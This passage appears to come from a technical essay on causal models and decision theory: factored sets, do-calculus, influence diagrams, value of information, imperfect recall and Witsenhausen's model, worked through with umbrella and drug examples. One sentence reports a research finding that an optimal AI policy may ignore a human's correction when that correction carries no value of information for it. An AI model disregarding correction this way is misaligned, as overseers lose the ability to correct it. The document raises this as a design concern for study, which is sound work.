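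Garrabrant replaces such an event with a more specific one that is counterfactable and comes no later. There are two standard ways to choose the replacement. The causal way replaces "takes the drug" with "would take the drug whether mild or severe", which reproduces surgery and gives a recovery rate of 0.5. The evidential way draws a complete setting of s, x₀ and x₁ at random, according to its probability given that the patient took the drug. This gives 0.68, the same as conditioning. Park and colleagues similarly distinguish whether a student who skipped a revision class and failed would have passed if forced to attend from whether the student would have passed if observed to attend.

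Garrabrant presents both methods as bad answers to the useful question of which details we left out when we described the event. The event "takes the drug" includes patients who take it for different reasons, and the factored set alone does not specify which reason to imagine.

### Do-calculus with regime indicators

Do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting probabilities under an intervention, with the aim of expressing them in terms of ordinary observations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The do-calculus*, the rules let us add or drop an observation, exchange an action for an observation, and add or drop an action. Each rule requires a d-separation in an altered graph, such as one without the arrows into the variables we set.

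It would be better to use one factored set throughout than to translate each altered graph into its own. A natural way to do this is to add a node for whether we intervene. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), Dawid gives a treatment X a regime indicator whose values are "set to 0", "set to 1" and "idle". When the indicator is idle, X follows its usual causes. The indicator is not random, but we can give each value any positive probability without affecting what happens within a regime.

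*Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) derives the rules of do-calculus from independences that involve these indicators. Write F_X and F_Z for the indicators of X and Z. When F_X sets X to a particular value, the conditions are:

| Rule | Change to the formula | Required independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add or drop the observation Z | Y and Z, given W |
| 2 | Exchange setting Z for observing Z | Y and F_Z, given Z and W |
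| 3 | Add or drop setting Z | Y and F_Z, given W |

(In its own version with indicators, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also removes the arrows out of Z for the second rule. This makes no difference, because we already know Z, which blocks any path that leaves it along those arrows.)

Adding the indicators to the graph and then applying the standard translation does not quite work. In the example with severity, X would have two parents, severity and F_X, so it would get six coins. Two of them would be for "set to 1", one for mild patients and one for severe patients, but nothing in the factored set requires both to land 1. Even when we set X to 1, its history would contain severity, and the arrow that the intervention should have removed would still have an effect.

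To fix this, we keep only the coins for the idle regime. If the indicator F_X specifies a value, X takes that value. Otherwise, X takes the value of x₀ or x₁. This leaves 384 elements instead of 6,144. When F_X is "set to 1", X is constant and its history is empty, so the factored set behaves like the altered graph.

We can test this by calculating the drug's effect from observations of severity, treatment and recovery. Let f be the factor for the indicator.

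1. The history of severity is {s}, and that of F_X is {f}. By the third rule, setting X does not change the proportion of mild patients.
2. Suppose we know that the illness is mild and that X = 1. Either we set X to 1, or the regime was idle and x₀ landed 1. This connects f and x₀, so the history of F_X is {f, x₀}. Recovery depends only on y₀₁. The histories are disjoint, so by the second rule we can replace "set to 1" with "observed to be 1". The same argument works for severe patients.
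3. The recovery rate if we treat everyone is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

If we do not know severity, the second step fails. Knowing that X = 1 then connects f with s, x₀ and x₁, and recovery depends on s, so the histories overlap. We therefore cannot replace the intervention with an observation. Doing so would give 0.68.

This works for every network. If the graph satisfies a rule's condition, the independence holds for all tables that fit the graph, including those from the factored set, so the histories are disjoint by the fundamental theorem. Conversely, disjoint histories guarantee the independence for every choice of probabilities, which lets us rewrite the formula. The three rules are complete, meaning they can find every effect of an intervention that ordinary probabilities determine, and the translation preserves all of these results. We can use either separate coins or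 response functions, because the conditions involve only nodes and indicators.

*Markov categories, causal theories, and the do-calculus* (2022) helps explain why the translation works. It derives the full do-calculus from probability theory and a smaller set of causal rules. One of these rules is that once we set a node's parents, setting any of its other non-descendants does not affect it. This follows directly in the factored set, because the parents' values select one coin and that coin alone determines the node.

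Factored sets avoid a problem that regime indicators cause in graphs. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) criticises Dawid for including three variables that determine one another: the regime, the treatment the patient would take without intervention (the intended treatment), and the treatment the patient receives. d-separation then misses some independences. For example, if we set the received treatment to 1, it is independent of the intended treatment, but an arrow still joins the two nodes. The paper suggests removing the received treatment from the graph, while Dawid removes the intended one. A factored set can include both. The intended treatment has the history {s, x₀, x₁} and the received treatment has an empty history once we set it, so the two are independent without any change to the model.

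## An umbrella decision as an influence diagram and as a Bayesian network

A causal model predicts what each action would lead to, but choosing one also requires knowing how good each outcome would be. In the 1992 paper *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, Shachter and Peot (2013) use the example of someone who hears a weather forecast and then decides whether to take an umbrella to work. In the influence diagram, an arrow goes from rain to the forecast, an information link goes from the forecast to the umbrella decision, and arrows go from both rain and the decision to the utility.

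Suppose that rain has probability 0.3 and that the forecast is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather. The utilities are:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 1 |

### Solving the diagram

Rain and the forecast have the same joint distribution as the sent and received bits on the noisy line, so we can reuse those probabilities:

| Forecast | Probability of rain | Expected utility with umbrella | Expected utility without |
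|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Dry | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The best policy is to take the umbrella only after a rain forecast. If we weight each utility by the joint probability of the weather and the forecast, the expected utility of this policy is

0.24 × 0.7 + 0.14 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.56 × 1 = 0.84

Without a forecast, taking the umbrella gives 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.77, and leaving it gives 0.7. The forecast is therefore worth 0.84 − 0.77 = 0.07. A perfect forecast would give 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.91, so it would be worth 0.14.

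We can get both numbers, 0.84 and 0.77, from the same sum by changing when we take the maximum. Write r for the weather, f for the forecast and d for the decision:

- with the forecast, Σ_f max_d Σ_r P(r) P(f | r) u(r, d) = 0.28 + 0.56 = 0.84
- without it, max_d Σ_f Σ_r P(r) P(f | r) u(r, d) = 0.77

Finding a probability in a Bayesian network requires only sums. As *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees* (2013) points out, solving an influence diagram requires alternating sums and maxima, and we can't in general change their order. A translation into a Bayesian network therefore needs a way to handle the maxima.

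### One network for each policy

The simplest translation is to fix a policy, as with the diet program. There are four deterministic policies here, so we get four Bayesian networks:

| Take the umbrella | Expected utility | Probability of rain, if we see the umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Only after a rain forecast | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Always | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Never | 0.70 | undefined |
| Only after a dry forecast | 0.63 | 0.10 |

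In all four networks, rain has probability 0.3 and the forecast is right 80% of the time. But an onlooker who sees the umbrella should conclude something different about the weather in each network, because the evidence it provides depends on the policy.

This translation loses nothing about the policy we fixed. If the diagram has functions and noise terms instead of tables, fixing a policy gives a structural causal model, so we can also ask about interventions and counterfactuals, as *Agent Incentives* does. But none of these networks contains the choice between policies. We could combine them by adding a node for the policy, much like the regime indicators in the drug trial, but someone would still have to compare the policies.

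Listing all the deterministic policies soon becomes impossible, since ten yes-or-no observations and two actions already give 2¹⁰²⁴ of them. For a single decision we don't need the list, because we can find the best action for each combination of observed values separately. Randomised policies can't do better than the best deterministic one, because their expected utilities are averages of those of deterministic policies.

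### Utility as the probability of success

The second translation needs only one network. Cooper (2013), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, a paper from 1988, replaces the utility node with a node that has two values, success and failure. The probability of success is the utility, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

P(success | r, d) = (u(r, d) − lowest utility) / (highest utility − lowest utility)

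Our utilities already run from 0 to 1, so they don't need rescaling. The umbrella decision becomes a chance node. Cooper gives its values any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, then sets the node to each action in turn and compares the probabilities of success given that action and the forecast. After a rain forecast, the probability of success is 0.74 with the umbrella and 0.37 without. The probabilities initially given to the decision node don't affect this comparison, because the node is always set to a particular action.

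Shachter and Peot reverse the question. They make the decision node uniform, condition on success, and ask which action is the most probable. After a rain forecast, the posterior probability of the umbrella is

0.74 / (0.74 + 0.37) ≈ 0.67

so the umbrella wins. This works because of Bayes' theorem. The posterior probability of an action is proportional to its prior probability times its expected utility, and the priors are equal. If we gave the umbrella a prior of 0.2 instead, its posterior would be 0.33 and we would leave it at home in the rain.

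A single query gives the whole policy. We condition on success alone, compute the joint distribution of the forecast and the umbrella, and pick the larger number in each row:

| Forecast | Umbrella | No umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.190 | 0.095 |
| Dry | 0.333 | 0.381 |

The posterior is useful for ranking actions, but it isn't a recommendation to choose among them at random with those probabilities. Taking the umbrella with its posterior probability, 0.67 after a rain forecast and 0.47 after a dry one, gives an expected utility of 0.76, while always taking it gives 0.77.

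The other probabilities in the conditioned network also change meaning. Before we condition on success, the probability of rain after a rain forecast is 0.63. Afterwards it is

0.24 × (0.7 + 0) / [0.24 × (0.7 + 0) + 0.14 × (0.8 + 1)] = 0.168 / 0.42 = 0.40

This probability is no longer a belief about the weather. Conditioning on success lowers it because success is more common on dry days. Success is also a collider between rain and umbrella, so conditioning on it makes them dependent even when we know the forecast. After a rain forecast and a success, the probability of rain is 0.6 if the person took the umbrella. It is 0 if they didn't, because going without one in the rain has utility 0 and so never succeeds.

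So the translation preserves the ranking of actions, but we have to compute the probabilities for the weather before conditioning on success. Cooper's version doesn't have this restriction because it never conditions on success.

### When an earlier choice affects a later one

Shachter and Peot's second example adds an earlier decision about which television station to watch for the forecast. If one station is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, the expected utilities with the best use of the umbrella are 0.84 and 0.805, so the first station is better.

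If we condition on success while both decision nodes are still uniform, the two stations rank equally. The probability of success is 0.735 with either one, because someone who takes the umbrella at random gains nothing from a better forecast. If the better station were even slightly more trouble to watch, we would choose the worse one.

Shachter and Peot therefore work backwards:

1. Find the best umbrella rule for each station and forecast, which is to take the umbrella exactly when the forecast is for rain.
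2. Replace the uniform table for the umbrella with this rule.
3. Condition on success again and find the more probable station. The posteriors are now 0.51 and 0.49.

When there are more decisions, they repeat these steps from the last to the first. Cooper gets the same result with a recursive calculation that tries each choice and averages over what the person might then observe. In effect, this builds a decision tree as it goes. Both methods assume that the person remembers everything relevant from the earlier decisions.

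### Policies as most probable assignments

The two kinds of problem are also linked more generally. Maximum a posteriori inference in a Bayesian network finds the most probable combination of values for some variables, given evidence about others and summing over the rest. *Equivalences between Maximum a Posteriori Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Mauá, 2014) shows how to turn any such problem into one of maximising expected utility, and vice versa.

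To go from decisions to assignments, Mauá first replaces each decision with several, one for each possible observation. The umbrella decision becomes "what to do after a rain forecast" and "what to do after a dry forecast", both made without observing anything. Further nodes select the decision that matches the actual forecast. The translation from a Bayesian network to a factored set model used the same method, with one coin for each table row.

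If there are several utility nodes, a chain of extra nodes combines them into one, whose probability of success is the average of their rescaled utilities. The new decisions then become uniform chance nodes, and we look for their most probable joint values given success. For the umbrella, each of the four policies has prior probability 1/4:

| Take the umbrella | Probability of this policy and success | Posterior |
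|---|---|---|
| Only after a rain forecast | 0.84 / 4 = 0.2100 | 0.286 |
| Always | 0.77 / 4 = 0.1925 | 0.262 |
| Never | 0.70 / 4 = 0.1750 | 0.238 |
| Only after a dry forecast | 0.63 / 4 = 0.1575 | 0.214 |

The assignment is now an entire policy, so this translation ranks all the policies within a single network. It also works when the person forgets things between decisions. (Mauá's formula relating the two maxima subtracts the lowest utility outside the fraction when it should be inside. This doesn't affect which policy wins.)

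In the other direction, we add a decision for each variable whose value we want. Each decision is a guess, made without observing anything, and the utility is 1 if all the guesses are right and the evidence variables have their observed values. Otherwise it is 0. The expected utility of a set of guesses is then the joint probability of those values and the evidence. If the evidence is a rain forecast, for example, guessing rain scores 0.24 and guessing dry scores 0.14. (The published construction starts its two chains of checks with fair coins, so its expected utility is actually a quarter of this probability, though the theorem has them equal. The best guess is the same.)

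Both reductions take polynomial time if the number of observations at each decision is bounded. Otherwise, the first can produce exponentially many new decisions. Going from assignments to decisions adds at most 4 to the graph's treewidth, and going the other way adds at most 5. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and the time needed for exact inference can grow exponentially with it.

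Translation can still make a problem harder to solve, because the reductions can introduce loops into a graph that had none, and some problems are easy only because their graphs have no loops. Maximising expected utility is one such problem when the variables are binary and there is a single utility node. Mauá notes that no efficient algorithm is known for the loopy network that results from the translation.

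The journal version, Mauá (2016), also uses the reductions to study decision problems in which we know only a set of possible values for each probability. Both versions let us use an algorithm for one problem on the other, but they don't make hard problems easy.

### Which observations can be valuable?

Computing the value of the forecast required every number in the model, but sometimes the graph alone is enough to show that an observation has no value. *Agent Incentives* gives an exact test for diagrams with one decision. The test applies to any variable X that the decision D does not influence, after an arrow from X to D is added if there isn't one already. X can have positive value of information if and only if some utility node downstream of D is not d-separated from X, given D and everything else observed at D.

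The forecast passes because the path forecast ← rain → utility is open. If the person can also see whether it is raining, rain is among the other observations and blocks the path, so the forecast has no value, whatever the probabilities and utilities are.

"Can have" means that at least one choice of tables and utilities gives X positive value, though others may not. With our utilities, taking the umbrella is better whenever the probability of rain is above 2/9. If the forecast were right only 55% of the time, a dry forecast would lower that probability from 0.30 to 0.26, and the person would still take the umbrella. The forecast would then have zero value, even though it carries information about the weather, because it would never change the decision.

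Completeness, the claim that every variable passing the test is valuable in some model, doesn't follow from the completeness of d-separation, because X and the utility can be dependent without X affecting the best action. The proof therefore constructs a model in which observing X does change the best action. When the path is simple, X reveals a fair coin and the decision has to match it, so observing X raises the expected utility from 0.5 to 1. When the path contains colliders, the model works like the encrypted message from earlier. X is the key, another observation is the encrypted bit, and the decision has to match the original bit, which the person can recover only with both.

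*Agent Incentives* applies the test to a program that predicts applicants' university grades from their high school and gender. In the assumed diagram, high school affects the grade through the quality of education, but gender doesn't affect performance, so only high school can be valuable to the predictor. The test can also expose a problem with an AI system's design. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) point out in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* that if a human's correction can influence a system only through observations that have no value to it, then some optimal policy ignores the correction.

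### A note by the door

When a person makes several decisions, it matters what they remember. Suppose a forgetful person hears the forecast in the evening and decides whether to leave a note by the door. In the morning they see whether there is a note, but they have forgotten the forecast and why they would have left one. The note affects utility only through the umbrella decision.

The best they can do is still 0.84, for example by leaving a note exactly when the forecast is for rain and taking the umbrella exactly when there is a note. But working backwards from uniform policies doesn't find this solution. If the person leaves notes at random, a note gives no information about the weather, so the best morning rule is always to take the umbrella. With that rule, the note has no effect, so no rule for leaving notes can improve on 0.77.

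The best morning rule depends on the evening rule. A note could just as well mean "dry", and then the person should take the umbrella when there is no note. A diagram is soluble if we can order its decisions so that the best rule for each one never depends on a rule we have yet to choose. The 2000 paper *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2013) introduced this idea for influence diagrams with limited memory, in which the person remembers only what the arrows into a decision show.

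van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, define it by giving each decision an extra parent that represents its policy. The diagram is soluble if there is an order of the decisions such that, for every decision D, the policy parents of all earlier decisions are d-separated from the utility nodes downstream of D, given D and its observations.

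In the note example, the path from the evening policy to the utility is

evening policy → note ← forecast ← rain → utility

The note is a collider that the person observes in the morning, so the path is open. Putting the morning decision first doesn't make the diagram soluble, because the morning policy affects utility through the umbrella whatever happened in the evening.

If the person remembers the forecast, the forecast blocks the path and the diagram becomes soluble. Every diagram is soluble if the person never forgets an earlier decision or observation. A diagram with forgetting can also be soluble if what was forgotten doesn't matter later. Nilsson and Lauritzen prove that, for soluble diagrams, starting with uniform policies and working backwards through the decisions always finds an optimal strategy.

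Their own example of forgetting is a pig breeder who keeps no records of individual pigs. Each month a vet tests a pig for a disease and decides whether to treat it. The best response to today's test depends on how likely the disease was beforehand, which depends in turn on the policy for earlier treatments. This diagram is also insoluble.

### The test for several decisions

To extend the test for one decision to soluble diagrams, we remove an information link that fails the test and repeat until every remaining link passes. The order of removal doesn't affect the final graph.

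The repetition is necessary because removing one link can make another fail the test. Suppose the person remembers both the forecast and the note. At first, the forecast passes the test for the evening decision, since it is informative about rain and the note can influence the utility through the umbrella. But the note fails the test for the morning decision, because someone who remembers the forecast learns nothing more from the note. Once we remove the link from note to umbrella, the note has no utility node downstream, so the link from forecast to note now fails and we remove it too.

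Nilsson and Lauritzen proved that removing these links never lowers the best expected utility. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse in 2022, that if the link from a chance node to a decision remains, observing that node has positive value in some model with that graph.

The hard part of the proof is that a later decision may be able to do an earlier one's job. Suppose we want to show that it can be valuable for the first decision to see a random bit, so we reward the person if the final action matches it. If the second decision can see the bit as well, the first has no need to. Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this by giving the second decision a task of its own:

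- The first decision selects one of two hidden bits, and the second sees only that bit and which one it is.
- The second decision must name one of the hidden bits and state its value. It can be certain of being right only by naming the one it saw.
- The person also gets a reward if the name matches the original random bit.

To guarantee both rewards, the first decision must select the hidden bit that matches the original random bit, which requires observing the random bit. With more decisions, the proof nests such tasks inside one another.

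The theorem covers observing chance nodes but not remembering past decisions. For example, someone hides a key and later has to find it. The hiding place passes the test because the success of the search depends on it. But a person who can plan ahead gains nothing by remembering the place, since they can decide always to use the same one.

### What is known about insoluble diagrams

Remembering a past decision can be valuable if that decision depended on something the person has since forgotten, which is why the note is worth 0.07. Carey and colleagues give a starker example, in which someone makes a first decision after seeing the result of a fair coin toss, then has to call the toss knowing only what they first decided. Remembering the first decision is worth 0.5 there.

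The two simplest arguments for ignoring an observation still work in insoluble diagrams. The decision may have no effect on utility, or the observation may tell us nothing more about utility given the decision and the other observations. Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published a stronger test in 2020, which can also identify past decisions that are safe to forget. One condition is roughly that utility is independent of the policies at the decisions being tested, given those decisions and the observations we plan to keep. Before checking this, we add any decision whose observations we already know to the variables we treat as known, just as D-separation does with deterministic nodes.

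Carey and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary in this sense: if it fails for every observation in a diagram, and neither of the two simple arguments applies anywhere, then every observation, including every remembered decision, is valuable in some model with that graph. Whether the other conditions are necessary remained open, so there was still no complete test for insoluble diagrams.

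More recent work has concentrated on solving such problems and measuring how hard they are. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes a strong equivalence between them and maximising a polynomial whose variables are the probabilities in the policies. For the forgetful person, let p and q be the probabilities of leaving a note after a rain forecast and a dry one, and let a and b be the probabilities of taking the umbrella with and without a note. The expected utility is

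0.70 + 0.14 [pa + (1 − p)b] − 0.07 [qa + (1 − q)b]

The products of evening and morning probabilities make the formula hard to maximise over both policies at once. If we hold either policy fixed, the formula is linear in the other and easy to maximise, but improving one policy at a time can get stuck, as we saw at 0.77. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026) instead represents a deterministic policy by 0-1 variables, one for each combination of an action and a thing the person might know.

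Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, ask how valuable information could be if we don't know the utilities. They measure its value as the ratio between the best expected utilities with and without it, and take the largest ratio over all non-negative utilities. With our utilities, the ratio for knowing the weather compared with having no forecast is 0.91 / 0.77, or about 1.18. The largest possible ratio is 2. We can reach it by giving utility 1 / 0.3 to an umbrella in the rain, 1 / 0.7 to no umbrella in dry weather, and 0 to the other two outcomes. The best expected utility is then 2 for someone who knows the weather and 1 for someone with no forecast.

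For a person who never forgets, the largest ratio from learning everything is always a whole number, and deciding whether it reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. The largest ratio from ceasing to forget can be a fraction, and the corresponding problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most computer scientists believe is strictly harder than NP. These results are for decision trees, which spell out every sequence of events, so they don't provide the missing graphical test.

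## The umbrella decision as a factored set model

We found no published translation of influence diagrams into factored set models in a brief search of preprints. Garrabrant's list of applications for factored sets includes agents that are part of the world they reason about, but the recipe in Garrabrant and colleagues covers only Bayesian networks. We can still derive a translation by applying that recipe to the umbrella example and treating the decision like any other node.

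### Five coins and four policies

| Coin | Probability of landing 1 | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.3 | Whether it rains |
| f₀ | 0.2 | Whether the forecast is for rain, if the day is dry |
| f₁ | 0.8 | Whether the forecast is for rain, if the day is rainy |
| d₀ | up to the person | Whether they take the umbrella after a dry forecast |
| d₁ | up to the person | Whether they take the umbrella after a rain forecast |

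The model has 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 binary factors and 2⁵ = 32 elements. In one element, r = 1, f₀ = 0, f₁ = 0, d₀ = 0 and d₁ = 1. It rains, the forecast is for dry weather because f₁ = 0, and the person goes without an umbrella because d₀ = 0. The value of d₁ doesn't affect what happens here, but d₁ = 1 means that they would have taken the umbrella after a rain forecast.

The two coins in the decision's block, {d₀, d₁}, can land in four ways, which are the four deterministic policies. If both coins land 1, the person always takes the umbrella, and if both land 0, they never do. These two policies are also the interventions that set the umbrella from outside. Under the other two, the choice depends on the forecast.

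Utility is a derived variable, because the weather and the umbrella determine it. To evaluate a policy, we keep the eight elements in which d₀ and d₁ have the policy's values and average the utility over them, using the probabilities of the other three coins. For the policy of taking the umbrella only after a rain forecast, this gives 0.84 again. More generally, if d₀ and d₁ land 1 with probabilities p₀ and p₁, the expected utility is

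0.70 + 0.14p₁ − 0.07p₀

This works for any finite influence diagram. Fixing a policy turns the diagram into a Bayesian network, and the recipe preserves the network's distribution, so every policy keeps its expected utility.

Structural time does not place the umbrella strictly before utility, because both have all five coins as their history. The proof that an ancestor comes strictly before its descendants relies on each node having its own block, and utility has none. Replacing utility with Cooper's success node would place success strictly after the umbrella. The success node has four coins, one for each combination of weather and action, so the model would have nine factors and 512 elements.

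### What has to come from outside

The factored set doesn't mark {d₀, d₁} as the decision. The forecast's block, {f₀, f₁}, has the same form, with one coin for each value of an earlier variable. If we label that block as the decision instead, and fix the rule that the umbrella is taken only after a rain forecast, we get a forecaster who sees the weather and chooses what to announce. The best policy is to tell the truth, with an expected utility of 0.91. So one factored set, with one utility, contains at least two decision problems with different solutions.

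We also have to specify which variable is utility. In the 2021 version of the theory, a variable is a partition of the 32 elements, and there are more than 10²⁶ of these. A partition records which elements have the same value but not what the values are, so someone who enjoys getting soaked, and whose utilities are the negatives of ours, has the same utility partition. The 2024 version lets variables have numerical values, but it does not specify which variable a person cares about.

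The instruction to maximise expected utility also comes from outside the model. A cautious person might maximise the worst possible utility instead. Always taking the umbrella guarantees at least 0.7, while every other policy can leave them soaked, with utility 0. They therefore always take the umbrella, and the forecast is worthless to them, even though the set and the utilities are the same as before.

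Finally, we need the probabilities of r, f₀ and f₁. A factored set model allows any probability distribution in which its factors are independent, whereas an influence diagram specifies its probability tables. To solve the decision, we hold these three fixed and vary only the probabilities of d₀ and d₁.

### Separate coins or one factor for the policy

Because d₀ and d₁ are independent, the decision maker randomises separately for each forecast. Game theorists call this a behavioural policy. Under a mixed policy, the decision maker instead picks one of the four deterministic policies at random and follows it. To represent mixed policies, we combine d₀ and d₁ into one factor with four values, just as we combined a patient's possible responses to a drug. This raises the number of free probabilities from two to three.

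With a single decision, the extra freedom has no effect on what happens. Only one forecast arrives, so only one of the two planned choices ever matters. These three mixed policies all take the umbrella with probability 1/2 after either forecast, and each has an expected utility of 0.735:

| Mixed policy | If they took it, would they have taken it after the other forecast? |
|---|---|
| "Always" or "never", half the time each | yes |
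| "Only after a rain forecast" or "only after a dry forecast", half the time each | no |
| All four policies equally often | with probability 1/2 |

They differ only in the counterfactual, and the version with separate coins can represent only the last of them.

When a player makes several decisions, whether mixed and behavioural strategies are equivalent depends on what the player remembers. A player has perfect recall if, at each decision, they remember everything they knew and did at their earlier ones. In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that if a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behavioural one that produces the same probabilities. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, prove a version for product sets that allows continuous choices and an order of moves that isn't fixed in advance. They also prove a converse, that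 the equivalence requires perfect recall.

The forgetful person who leaves a note by the door shows what goes wrong without it. They have two possible observations in the evening and two in the morning. We can factor their policies in three ways:

| Factors for the two decisions | Free probabilities |
|---|---|
| Four coins, one for each observation | 4 |
| Two factors with four values, one for each decision | 6 |
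| One factor with 16 values | 15 |

The top two versions produce the same distributions over the nodes because they differ only by gluing coins within a block. The last version glues two blocks together, which can create new distributions.

Suppose the person paid for a private forecast and wants to hide it from a neighbour who can read the note. The person tosses a fair coin once to decide whether a note will mean "rain" or "dry", and uses the same code in the evening and the morning. The neighbour doesn't know the code, so they can't learn anything about the forecast from the note. The person still takes the umbrella exactly when the forecast is for rain, so their expected utility is 0.84.

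No behavioural policy can do this. To keep the forecast secret, the person must leave a note with the same probability after either forecast. The morning choice is then independent of the weather. If s is the overall probability of taking the umbrella, the expected utility is 0.70 + 0.07s, which is at most 0.77. The single toss works as an encryption key for both the evening and morning decisions. In the factored set, it is a factor in both decisions' histories, so the umbrella is no longer structurally independent of the forecast given the note.

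If the person remembers the forecast, they don't need a key. They can toss a coin to decide whether to leave a note, ignore the note in the morning, and take the umbrella exactly when they remember a rain forecast. This behavioural policy gives the same probabilities for the weather, forecast, note and umbrella.

If the person has no wish for secrecy, no mixed policy has higher expected utility than the best deterministic policy, even when the person forgets. We can therefore use separate coins to find an optimal policy for a forgetful person, but not to describe everything that person could do.

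### Which theorems carry over

The independences among the nodes carry over. For example, d-separation implies that rain and the umbrella are independent given the forecast. If the forecast is for rain, the histories of rain and the umbrella are {r, f₀, f₁} and {d₁}, which are disjoint. By the fundamental theorem, they are therefore independent given that forecast for all probabilities of the five coins, and so for every policy.

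The value-of-information criterion from *Agent Incentives* carries over only in part. Its claim that an observation has no value if it fails the graphical test has a counterpart in the factored set. If the forecast and utility are structurally independent given the umbrella, each action has the same expected utility after either forecast. The same action is therefore best after both, so the forecast has no value.

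The converse, that an observation which passes the test is valuable in at least one model, doesn't carry over to factored set models, because it relies on our being able to choose the utility function as well as the probabilities. A factored set model leaves the probabilities open, but its utility function is fixed once we have said which variable is utility.

Two other people who hear the same forecast illustrate the difference. One wears a waterproof coat, so an umbrella is just something extra to carry. Their utility is 0.5 in the rain and 1 in dry weather, minus 0.1 if they take the umbrella. The other walks to work through a tunnel and has utility 1 without an umbrella and 0.9 with one, whatever the weather.

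| Person | Are forecast and utility structurally independent given the umbrella? | Can the forecast be valuable for some probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | no | yes |
| Waterproof coat | no | no |
| Tunnel | yes | no |

The graph is the same for all three if we keep the arrow from rain to utility, so the forecast can be valuable according to the graphical test. Histories correctly rule this out for the person in the tunnel, because utility is constant once we know the action. They don't rule it out for the person in the coat, because that person's utility depends on the weather and the forecast gives information about the weather. But the forecast has no value for that person either, since leaving the umbrella at home is better in any weather.

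In this diagram, the forecast can be valuable for some probabilities of r, f₀ and f₁ if and only if no action is best in every kind of weather. If one action is always best, the person can take it without listening to the forecast. Otherwise, the forecast has positive value when it is perfect and rain and dry weather both have positive probability, because any fixed action is then worse than the best response in at least one kind of weather. This condition depends on comparing the sizes of utilities, which histories don't include.

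We can recover the theorem for the umbrella by letting the utilities vary. With the success node, each combination of weather and action has its own coin, whose probability of landing 1 is that combination's utility. The independent probabilities for the nine coins then cover every table and every utility function with values between 0 and 1. The forecast is valuable for some of these probabilities exactly when it and success are structurally dependent given the umbrella.

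Other diagrams may also need a larger set. In the proof by van Merwijk and colleagues for several decisions, a decision has to specify one of two hidden bits and its value, which requires four options. If each decision factor in our model has only two values, that construction doesn't fit, whatever probabilities and utilities we choose. The theorem is about a graph, for which we can still choose how many values each node has, whereas in a factored set model those numbers are already fixed.

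### Witsenhausen's model

Another way to describe decisions with a product set is much older. In 1971 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen proposed what he called the intrinsic model, in which decisions are there from the start. As Heymann and colleagues restate it, the model consists of

- a set of agents, each of whom makes one decision
- a set of states of Nature, which cover everything that nobody decides
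- a set of possible actions for each agent
- an information field for each agent.

A configuration is a state of Nature together with an action for every agent. In the finite case, an agent's information field amounts to a partition of the configurations, and the agent can tell only which part contains the actual configuration. A policy is a function from configurations to actions that is constant on each part.

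In the umbrella decision, the states of Nature are the eight combinations of values of r, f₀ and f₁. With two actions, there are 8 × 2 = 16 configurations. The agent's information field divides these into those with a rain forecast and those with a dry one, so there are 2² = 4 policies, each a function defined on the configurations. The factored set has 8 × 4 = 32 elements because each element contains a whole policy, while a configuration contains only the action taken.

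Preferences are specified separately here too. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (Buchholtzer and De Lara, 2025) describes a supplier who sets electricity prices once a year and a consumer who chooses how much to use each day. The model has 366 agents but only two players. The agents, their actions and their information define the rules of the game. The modeller then assigns the agents to players and gives each player an objective and either a belief about Nature or another way of judging risk.

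An influence diagram has no cycles, so a policy always leads to a definite outcome. Witsenhausen's model has no graph to guarantee this, so we need to check it. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose left or right and each sees the other's choice. If both copy what they see, there are two consistent outcomes. If Alice copies and Bob does the opposite, there are none. A model is solvable if every combination of policies gives exactly one outcome in every state of Nature.

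We can turn any finite solvable model into a factored set model by extending the umbrella recipe. We use one factor for Nature, or several if Nature is itself a product. We also use one factor for each part of each agent's information field, and the values of that factor are the agent's actions. An element then gives a state of Nature and a policy for every agent, and solvability guarantees that these determine a single configuration. This construction is also a derivation rather than a published theorem, but it covers some situations that no influence diagram can describe directly.

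### When a coin decides who moves first

Suppose Alice and Bob each choose left or right. Alice goes first if a coin lands heads, and Bob goes first if it lands tails. Whoever goes second sees the other's choice before choosing.

An influence diagram with one node for each person's choice would need arrows in both directions between the two nodes, which would form a cycle. If the nodes were "first move" and "second move" instead, the coin would determine which person each node belongs to.

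Witsenhausen's model has eight configurations. Alice's information field has three parts: heads, tails with Bob going left, and tails with Bob going right. Bob's also has three: tails, heads with Alice going left, and heads with Alice going right. The model is solvable because, whether the coin lands heads or tails, the first mover's policy determines the first action and the second mover's policy then determines the second. Witsenhausen calls a model causal if we can order the agents in this way, even if the order depends on what happens.

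The corresponding factored set has seven binary factors and 128 elements. The factor c is the coin, a is Alice's choice if she moves first, and a_L and a_R are her replies if Bob moves first and chooses left or right. Bob's factors b, b_L and b_R are defined in the same way.

| Variable | History | Given heads | Given tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's choice | {c, a, a_L, a_R, b} | {a} | {b, a_L, a_R} |
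| Bob's choice | {c, b, b_L, b_R, a} | {a, b_L, b_R} | {b} |

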